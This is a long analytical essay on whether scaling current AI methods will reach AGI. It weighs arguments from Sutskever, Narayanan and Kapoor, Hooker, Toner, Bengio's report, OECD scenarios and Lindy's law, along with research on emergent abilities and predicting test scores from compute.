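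Sutskever asked why models did extremely well on difficult tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. A model could fix one bug but introduce a second, then bring back the first when fixing the second. He compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Models resemble the first student because developers collect every competition problem they can find, create more, and train on all of them. He suspects that teams also design RL tasks with public benchmarks in mind. If models generalize poorly, this kind of training would produce high scores but disappointing work.

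Sutskever accepts that hundreds of millions of years of evolution prepared people for vision and movement. As a five-year-old, he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive, despite having seen little of the world outside his parents' house. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them quickly and use them reliably. He infers that people have a better learning method than current models. He has ideas about what it is but said that circumstances prevent him from discussing them, so nobody outside SSI can assess them. He also raised the possibility that neurons do more computing than scientists think, which would make matching people harder.

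Sutskever and LeCun compare people with models in incompatible ways. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's training data and still understands what he or she knows more deeply. LeCun says that a four-year-old has had more data than the model. Both can be right only because Sutskever has something like language in mind and LeCun counts raw vision. If a byte of vision counts as much as a byte of text, people learn less efficiently than Sutskever suggests, and if it counts for less, LeCun's argument is weaker.

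Sutskever's forecast includes all three kinds of limit. He said pretraining will run out of data, which is an input limit. He also said a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, which is a claim about diminishing returns. And he expects current approaches to "go some distance and then peter out", still improving but never becoming a human-like learner, which is a ceiling. He expects that kind of learner in five to 20 years. He thinks companies whose methods have stalled could still earn very large revenue, so strong sales wouldn't prove him wrong.

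This argument is weakest in its step from slow learning to a ceiling on ability. A student who needs 10,000 hours of practice can still become an excellent programmer, and an AI developer can give a model that much practice. Sutskever himself says that a value function, an internal sense of how things are going before the final result is in, would make RL more efficient, but that RL could do the same things more slowly without one. Larger models also need fewer examples, so scaling provides some of the efficiency he wants. His argument is strongest for work in which examples are scarce, such as a new job at a particular company, where nobody can provide 10,000 hours of practice.

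He has also announced the end of scaling before. The December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him telling Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling and that the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery". A year later, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling. The 2024 essay warned that it was premature to declare model scaling dead.

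Sutskever's company is the best clue to what he thinks now. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a first product might be close. SSI is the most prominent of a wave of new research companies. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 founded in two years, with a combined $23 billion in funding. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Investors evidently think new methods are worth a bet, but so far these companies have produced little that an outsider could compare with a scaled-up language model.

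### The economic version

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI scaling myths," a 2024 post on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. One of their reasons is that models may be able to do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If so, more data will stop helping once it no longer adds new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor leaned toward this view but called the evidence incomplete.

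Narayanan and Kapoor gave more space to economics. A technological trend can end suddenly because companies stop wanting to continue it. In the 2000s, chipmakers decided that faster clock speeds cost too much and did little for overall performance. Airplanes stopped getting faster in the 1970s, mainly because fuel efficiency came to matter more in the market. Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models might be next, since cost was now limiting adoption more than capability was. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least as good. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and was more capable. They concluded that building bigger models looked like a poor business decision, even if it would bring new abilities. This argument is closest to an input limit, because companies would decline to pay for the next step.

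Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about model size, though, and they expected training compute to keep growing. A smaller model needs more training to reach the same ability, but it costs less to run. Developers train a model once and pay to run it for every user, so the extra training can pay for itself. Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters used 20 times as much training compute as the first Llama of about the same size. This is still scaling, but with more data and compute instead of more parameters. OpenAI's training run for Astra suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor were right about compute.

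Sara Hooker, former head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, has emphasized this shift the most. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better, in order to assess rules that apply to models above a set amount of training compute. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2026), argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, repeats her main examples. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, an earlier model with over 20 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's former lab, outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

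A comparison of parameter counts alone isn't evidence against scaling, because the smaller model might have used more compute. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B used about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24 to train on 3.5 trillion. Llama performed better with about a fifth of the compute, so longer training can't be the whole explanation. The Chinchilla formula, with its published constants, wrongly predicts a lower loss for Falcon (1.88) than for Llama (1.95). Cleaner data and better training methods, which the formula doesn't include, must have more than made up the difference.

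Hooker gives strong evidence that model size is a poor measure of ability, and fairly strong evidence that compute is a poor way to rank models made at different times by different teams. This is a problem for compute thresholds, but it doesn't show that more compute stops helping when the method stays the same. Meta trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens. The larger model used nearly nine times the compute and comfortably beat the smaller one. Developers who find a better method can also scale it up.

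Hooker's remaining claim is about diminishing returns: if methods improve this quickly, the next dollar may do more good in research than in chips. That could well be true, but two pairs of models can't establish it. We would need to compare the cost of finding the better methods with the cost of getting the same gain from more compute.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved their argument away from scaling. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a new species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than gaps in those abilities will. They also take seriously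 the idea that AI could automate AI research.

They have not embraced the case for scaling, however. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Fast progress may come from new techniques as well as scale, so their current view doesn't contradict what they wrote in 2024. But it is much less confident than "virtually no chance", and it no longer depends on scaling stopping. If it is right, scores on checkable tasks will keep rising while open-ended work lags. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve.

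### What researchers as a group think

Critics of scaling often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as a sign that most of the field agrees with them. The survey appeared in AAAI's March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

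The question's wording is ambiguous. By early 2025, current approaches included RL and long chains of reasoning, but a respondent might have had only bigger pretraining runs in mind. It is also unclear whether a transformer with a new kind of memory would count as a scaled-up current approach. Someone who holds the weak version of the case for scaling, as Hassabis does, could have answered "unlikely" without inconsistency. The 76% therefore combines people who reject only the strong version with people who think the whole approach is a dead end, and the answers don't show how many there are of each.

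The respondents chose to reply, so they are not a random sample of the field. Academics have a professional interest in new ideas because few of them can afford a frontier training run, just as lab executives have a financial interest in scaling. The respondents also answered before GPT-5 came out, and more than a year before a language model disproved the conjecture that Altman now cites against his critics.

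## The case that nobody knows where progress will stop

Supporters and critics of scaling both claim to know roughly where current methods lead. A third group thinks that nobody has the evidence to say, and that governments and companies should plan for that uncertainty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, gave an early version of this view in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that people who thought AGI was too far off for useful safety work, and proposed to start when it was closer, would get no clear signal that the time had come. He wrote that important technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to scientists working on them.

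Yudkowsky also doubted that people would act on weaker signs. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm, which works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

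*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a breakthrough can seem decades away even to the people about to make it. A commenter on the website MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite history, having been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. We would expect both patterns in a field whose members can't judge how far they have left to go.

### Why nobody can name the stopping point

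The current argument is that no evidence yet shows where progress will stop. Its supporters claim that no theory predicts which abilities will appear at which scale, that researchers only partly understand why scaling laws hold, and that confident forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic.

The broadest support comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations. It found that researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular abilities, or where diminishing returns will start to constrain progress. For example, models got much better at adding large numbers all at once, when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. A test with the old prompt would have missed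 an ability the models already had. Anyone who wants to prove that current methods have a ceiling also has to rule out this kind of mistake.

Scaling laws don't show where progress will stop. Bengio and colleagues agree with Marcus that the laws may stop holding at larger scales. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a 2026 paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, adds that some theories partly explain the laws but none guarantees useful gains from further scaling.

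Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It got one in July 2025. Others were too optimistic and kept predicting, for decades, that AI was ten years away.

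However, recent forecasts may have underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it. Williams is skeptical that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks the record on AI's abilities favors people who expected fast progress over many of their critics. He points to a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. It is easy to pick out a good forecaster in hindsight. Still, if forecasters have lately tended to underestimate AI, that is some evidence about future progress, even if nobody knows where it will stop.

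Some limits are also better understood than others. Analysts can count chips and power stations, and Hobbs and colleagues expect power to start constraining the growth of training runs around 2030 if that growth continues at its current pace. Developers can use a fitted curve to estimate diminishing returns in loss, though the estimate is shaky. Nobody can estimate a ceiling on what current methods can achieve in either way, because that would take a theory connecting scale to abilities. The case that nobody knows is therefore strong about how capable current methods could become, but much weaker about how long developers can keep increasing the inputs.

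### Toner's tech tree

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, became interested in the problem because news reports kept contradicting each other. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025), she recalls 2022 headlines about deep learning hitting a wall, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was struggling to get the results it wanted from larger pretraining runs. On the same day, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that Chollet, a well-known skeptic, called a significant breakthrough on his ARC tests. Toner thought there was some truth in both stories.

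Toner finds it unhelpful to ask whether developers can scale language models to AGI, because they have done more than enlarge GPT-1. They have also changed the architecture and the data, and added reasoning and the ability to act as agents. She asks instead whether the field is on a good branch of the "tech tree", a map of possible technologies in which each discovery opens the way to others. The current branch might keep producing progress for a long time, or researchers might have to backtrack a little and try a neighboring branch, or go back a long way and perhaps give up deep learning altogether.

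This framing avoids the argument over whether RL counts as scaling. Under it, people like Hassabis, who wants one or two additions to current models, and people like LeCun, who wants to replace them, disagree about how far back the field has to go. But it also adds a reason for uncertainty, because how far the branch extends depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Researchers at AI companies told Toner that a big part of their job is finding new things to scale, such as training on reasoning or on images and video. Even a complete theory of today's scaling laws wouldn't predict those discoveries.

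Toner gives evidence on both sides. In favor of the current branch, progress over the past 10 to 15 years has come from many small and medium-sized improvements, without needing a dramatic breakthrough, and widespread use of AI now gives developers data to train the next models. Against it, models still invent facts and often fail to recognize their own mistakes. They may do something impressive once but can't repeat it reliably enough to succeed 95% or 99% of the time. When Toner spoke in May 2025, the gains from pretraining also seemed to be slowing a little, while each further step cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

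Toner's best example is a chart from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It shows models' time horizon doubling about every seven months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Some people extrapolated the line to month-long tasks by 2030. Others pointed out that a 50% success rate is of little practical use, that METR had to remove the tasks from their normal context, and that the tasks covered only software and reasoning problems. Toner thought we would have to wait to find out who was right.

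A year and a half later, the evidence has favored the extrapolators on speed. Williams notes that the doubling time since 2024 has been closer to three or four months, so progress has been faster than even they expected. The objections about what the tasks leave out still stand, since faster progress on the same kind of task can't resolve them.

### Two meanings of "nobody knows"

Someone who says that nobody knows where progress will stop may mean that nobody can give probabilities at all, or that the probabilities are spread over a wide range of outcomes. These two views lead to different ways of planning.

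Hobbs and colleagues are closer to the first meaning. They describe four scenarios for 2030, call all four plausible, and decline to assign probabilities to them. To make the scenarios concrete, they extrapolate time horizons for several kinds of task. These are their assumptions and results for software:

| Scenario | What happens to the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
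|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It levels off at twice its 2025 value | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | It keeps doubling every seven months | About a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

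Hobbs and colleagues count a day as 24 hours of human work, so a two-day task is longer than a normal working week. In their final scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks but mostly lags behind them at physical ones. They assume each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, but admit that this figure is fairly arbitrary and show how the date changes with other rates. The final scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30% and in 2034 at 3%, and with no acceleration it might come by 2037. Nobody has measured the acceleration precisely enough to choose between these rates, so someone could accept the whole method and still be unsure of the date by a decade.

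Later results have already ruled out the row in which software progress stalls at 4-hour tasks. The paper uses information up to October 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of problems. Software progress could still stall, but no longer at roughly its 2025 level. The range of plausible futures therefore narrowed within about a year, even though nobody had found a theory of scaling.

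The experts behind the paper were less agnostic than its lack of probabilities suggests. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine of them, and their expectations for 2030 mostly matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. All nine still thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible and had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. Their agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker confirmation than it looks, because seven of the nine had chaired that report or served as its senior advisers, and the report takes its scenarios from the OECD paper.

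One of those seven is Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, who chairs the report. In January 2026 he told the Guardian, in *'We could hit a wall'*, that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". He meant an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly, and he warned that it could cause a financial crash. In the same interview, he called stalling "a minority scenario" and said continued progress was more likely, as quoted in Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

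These statements are compatible, and they fit the second meaning of "nobody knows". Bengio thinks one outcome is more probable but gives the other a substantial chance. By definition, today's evidence can't reveal a difficulty that nobody foresees, so a smooth record of progress shouldn't reduce its probability to zero.

Other forecasters have put numbers on this kind of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought the outcome less likely than not, and although their medians differ by a factor of 2.5, both are specific enough to be useful.

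Neither meaning makes all outcomes equally likely. If nobody can give probabilities, nobody can say that they are equal. And if someone spreads their probabilities widely, "equal" depends on how they divide up the future. Equal odds for the OECD's four scenarios would put the chance that progress stalls or slows at 50%. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* divides the same period into three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Equal odds for those would put the chance of a slowdown at 33%, on the same evidence.

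### Lindy's law

Forecasters who can't model a process need another way to estimate a probability. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) recommends Lindy's law, which he also applied to the wait for a new paradigm. He was replying to people who dismiss forecasts of continued AI progress by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and later flattens out. He agrees, but thinks this doesn't show when the curve will flatten, and that forecasters have often predicted the flattening too early.

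Alexander explains the rule with two geysers. A sign beside one says that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should doubt that it will erupt in the next hour, since that would mean they had happened to arrive at the end of that long wait. The other geyser's sign says that it last erupted ten minutes ago, so it is quite likely to erupt within the hour.

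The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a trend has lasted t years, and let f be the fraction of its total life that has already passed. Someone with no idea whether the trend is young or old can treat f as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend's total life is t/f. It will last at least s more years if t/f is at least t + s, or in other words if f is no more than t/(t + s). Because f is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance of that is the same number:

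P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

The second geyser has a 10/70 chance of not erupting for at least another 60 minutes, so the chance that it erupts within the hour is about 86%. The chance that the first geyser erupts within the hour is less than one in 800 million.

Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, which makes t seven years. The chance of at least seven more years is then 7/14, or one half, and the chance of at least 14 more is one third. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 2/9, which gives his figure of 22%. Seven more years is the median, though he describes it as how much longer the trend should last "on average". The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to extremely long durations.

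How long something has lasted doesn't always help predict how much longer it will last. A reader who commented on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 after a hundred rolls without a one, because each roll is independent. Lindy's law is closer to rolling a die with an unknown number of sides. A long run without a one is then evidence that the die has many sides, so the expected wait grows.

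The formula gives the chance that a trend continues. Working out the chance that the trend leads to AGI also requires an estimate of how far away AGI is, which Lindy's law doesn't provide. If AGI needs three more years of the present trend, the trend has a 70% chance of lasting long enough. The chance falls to 41% if AGI needs ten years, and to 26% if it needs 20.

### How much weight the rule can bear

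The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander himself calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice and mentions 2017 as an alternative. Other dates are just as easy to defend:

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 11% | 20% |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 18% | 31% |
| 2019, the usual start of the scaling era | 7 | 22% | 36% |
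| 2024, reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 67% |

Under the rule, the chance that the trend ends by 2028 could be anywhere from one in nine to one in two, depending on a choice that the rule gives no basis for making.

Applying the rule requires deciding what counts as the same trend. Alexander's example of a sigmoid is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, before leveling off at about 3,500 kilometers an hour. The trend for propeller planes ended while the overall record kept rising. In AI, two people could apply the rule correctly and reach different conclusions, because one might track the gains from bigger pretraining runs since 2019 and conclude that the trend is already weakening, while the other could track AI's overall abilities since 2010 and see no break.

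Lindy's law is also meant for processes with no known time limit, and growth in some of the inputs to AI has one. Bengio and colleagues put the compute for a current frontier training run at about $500 million, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of the largest runs rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, a single run would cost roughly $675 billion in seven years and about $900 trillion in 14, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Lindy's law gives a trend that began in 2019 a one in three chance of lasting another 14 years, which is absurdly high for this growth in spending. AI's abilities could keep improving for that long, but something other than increased spending would have to drive the improvement.

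Another weakness is that the derivation treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. The question of when scaling will end comes up after scaling has gone on long enough to make AI important, or after a disappointing model comes out, and a trend may be more likely than usual to be near its end at such times.

Individual cases can't settle how well the rule works. The speed of passenger aircraft rose from 1930 to 1960, so in 1960 the rule would have given it even odds of rising until 1990 and a 97% chance of rising for at least one more year. Speeds instead leveled off at about 500 knots, and an engineer who knew how steeply drag increases near the speed of sound could have made a much better forecast. The rule underestimated how long scaling would last. In 2020, one year into the scaling era, it would have given the trend only a one-in-seven chance of reaching 2026. Neither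 result is improbable enough to refute a rule about probabilities. A fair test would apply the rule at random points in many trends and count how often they lasted as long again as they already had.

Alexander accepts much of this. He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Lindy's law is for people who don't have that understanding or don't trust those who claim to have it. When people insist that AI will stop short of some worrying level and claim to understand the process, he therefore asks them for a model that covers such things as data center growth and the speed of algorithmic progress, and for an explanation of where the existing models go wrong. If they instead treat AI as a black box, he asks them to explain why they aren't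 using Lindy's law.

It is reasonable to ask critics who confidently predict that progress is about to stop what model they base that on. But many people have some relevant knowledge and no complete model. Someone with no theory of intelligence can still know that no company will spend $900 trillion on a training run. Believers in scaling should face the same question, since they rarely say how much more scaling AGI would take or how they know.

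For people in between, 22% is best treated as a starting point and adjusted for what is known about inputs. Bengio and colleagues conclude that chips and energy probably won't stop the growth of compute before about 2030, although investment might, which makes an early stop somewhat less likely. The cost of later training runs makes the spending trend much less likely to last a very long time. Together, these adjustments make a stop in the 2030s more likely than the bare rule implies, at least for progress that depends on ever larger spending.

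### Planning without a forecast

People who think nobody knows where progress will stop usually conclude that governments should prepare for several outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues advise policymakers to consider the full range, from a plateau to AI that surpasses people. The 2024 edition of the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes scenarios as a way to find a course of action that works under a range of future conditions, not as predictions. Better tests of how AI performs in real jobs, for example, would be useful whether progress stalls or speeds up, so a government can justify paying for them without estimating how likely either is.

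Other decisions do require a bet. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The pace of adoption makes the timing harder to judge, because rules may be premature if businesses take up new abilities more slowly than expected, or too late if they do so faster.

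One way to handle such bets is to compare the harm from each possible mistake. Suppose that preparing for rapid progress uses one unit of resources, that being caught unprepared loses 20, and that preparation would prevent the whole loss. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of rapid progress is above 5%. A policymaker could think rapid progress unlikely and still have good reason to prepare for it. Williams, himself a skeptic, knows of no conclusive argument against imminent superintelligence, so he thinks skeptics have to allow that they may be wrong, and that this should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

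The same reasoning applies to a stall, but the losses would fall on investors. The Guardian quotes David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, as writing that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. Landymore cites a Morgan Stanley projection that spending on AI data centers will reach $2.9 trillion by 2028. If Cahn is right, investors have made a large bet on one outcome, and a stall, Bengio's "minority scenario", would ruin many of them. A pension fund can therefore sensibly prepare for a stall while a safety regulator prepares for rapid progress, even if they agree on how likely each is.

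Critics of this reasoning reply that ignorance can justify anything. Alexander himself has attacked one example, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He accused the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called the course of AI radically uncertain, of reasoning this way. A more charitable version of the argument is that when the future is so open, any one detailed story about it, including a disastrous one, is unlikely to come true. That is correct, but it doesn't show that a bad outcome is unlikely, since many different stories end badly. Similarly, low odds of progress stopping in any particular month don't show that it will never stop.

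Knowing nothing about where progress will stop is also a poor reason to prepare for the worst. A planner without probabilities might choose whatever limits the damage in the worst case, but people can always imagine a worse case, and the planner has no reason to ignore it. The same method could justify banning large training runs because they might produce something dangerous, or subsidizing them because a rival country might reach AGI first. This problem is most serious for people who refuse to give any probabilities. Those who give rough ones can at least say how much they would give up to avoid each outcome, and others can dispute their numbers.

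Rough probabilities are also easier to revise, which is why people who hold this view put so much emphasis on watching for early signs. Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring how AI does on real-world tasks, how fast algorithms improve, and whether models gain qualitatively new abilities. When the first edition of their yearly report came out in January 2025, reasoning models were still new and their implications uncertain. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the team decided to publish interim updates because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

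Yudkowsky's objection to waiting for a signal is still a problem for this approach, because a signal is only useful if people have agreed beforehand what they will do when they see it. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in 30 years. It might make sense to delay some of the preparations. But anyone who proposed to do nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule of what to start and how many years before the landing. If they couldn't, Yudkowsky would conclude that they were procrastinating.

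## Does lower prediction error mean more ability?

Scaling laws predict loss, but the argument about AGI is over what models can do. To predict ability from compute, a forecaster first uses a scaling law to estimate the average loss that a planned training run should reach. The forecaster must then estimate from that loss how often the model will get a particular kind of task right, and work out what score that would earn on a test. Only the first step has a well-tested formula.

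A clear gain in ability may barely change the average loss, as Gwern's example of "he" and "she" showed. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1% to 90%. The larger model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss is only 0.0007 lower as a result. By the Chinchilla formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by about 0.07, which is a hundred times as much, so nobody could spot the new ability from the loss curve.

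### Sudden jumps in test scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23, so the threshold depended on the model as well as the task. Some techniques also needed a minimum scale. For example, prompting LaMDA to write out its reasoning helped with math word problems only when training compute reached about 10^23 operations.

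One of these cases shows why claims to have found a ceiling deserve caution. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google then trained PaLM with a similar design and about eight times the compute, and it scored well above chance.

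But Wei and colleagues also found that on six of the tasks, small models had been assigning steadily higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of scoring had produced the jumps. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. When they scored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence a model got right, performance improved gradually as models grew, Quanta Magazine reported.

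Under this kind of scoring, errors compound as they do in the long tasks that concern Marcus. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability p, it passes with probability p^10. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from about 3% to 35%. The link to loss is just as direct. The loss on each step is −ln p, so the score is *e* raised to the power of minus ten times that loss. In the table below, each row halves the loss per step:

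| Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.713 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 0.357 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.178 | 84% | 17% |
| 0.089 | 91% | 41% |
| 0.045 | 96% | 64% |

A researcher looking only at the right-hand column would see almost no change in the first two rows and then a sharp rise. The left-hand column falls by the same proportion from each row to the next, as it would under a power law if each row used the same multiple of the previous row's compute.

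Wei and colleagues had anticipated this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some of the jumps came on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right. But a multiple-choice question still has a threshold, since the model earns the mark only if it ranks the right option above the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism: a test converts a smoothly rising underlying score into pass or fail. Results can also mislead when a test mixes easy and hard questions. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci note in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that scores on the two can move in opposite directions as models grow, which makes the total look flat.

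Some sudden jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same data. Models with equal loss got equal scores on a range of tasks, whatever their size. But on certain tasks, ability appeared only after loss had fallen below a threshold, even when the researchers used a continuous measure. This is good evidence that loss predicts ability when the data and architecture stay the same. It doesn't help much in forecasting a new ability, because nobody knows where the threshold is until someone trains a model past it.

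A transformer's structure can also cause real jumps in ability. It computes in layers, one after another, so a task that needs many steps in sequence may need a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer with too few layers cannot solve at a given difficulty. More training text wouldn't help such a model, but more layers would, so the limit applies to that network and not to transformers in general.

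The scoring explanation therefore accounts for many of the jumps, but probably not all. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that bigger models do perform better, but that he had seen no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. For someone who needs a correct total, a jump is real even if scoring explains it, but researchers might have been able to predict it with a finer measure. A score of zero is weak evidence of a ceiling until researchers have tried partial credit and different prompts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends. If a finer measure is also flat, the case for a ceiling is stronger, though it can still be wrong, as Word in Context shows.

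### Predicting test scores from compute

If abilities improve smoothly on the right measure, researchers should be able to predict test scores from compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves. The data cover six tests and the period from 2022 to March 2026. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

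Different teams often start from the same pretrained model and refine it in different ways, so models with equal pretraining compute can get very different scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated what is attainable instead of what is typical. For each amount of compute, they looked for the score that 98% of models do not exceed. An S-shaped curve fitted this boundary well:

boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀C))

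C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + H is the score at which the curve flattens. The constants a and b determine where the curve rises and how steeply. At 10^24 operations, for example, the boundary was 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics test and 56% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge.

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a boundary to one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models at or below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The method failed on the mathematics test, where too many newer models scored above the boundary, and to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions. Even at a fixed size of 13 billion parameters,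 the attainable mathematics score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept their lead, the attainable score for that size rose from 15% to 52%.

Being within two points is less impressive than it sounds, because even a boundary set much too high would have 100% of models below it and miss the 98% target by only two points. A flat boundary that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolating by testing each curve only over the range of compute that both periods covered. They showed that the maximum score for a given amount of compute usually stayed about the same a few months later. They did not test whether the curve would predict the score of a model ten times larger than any in the data, which is the question that matters for AGI.

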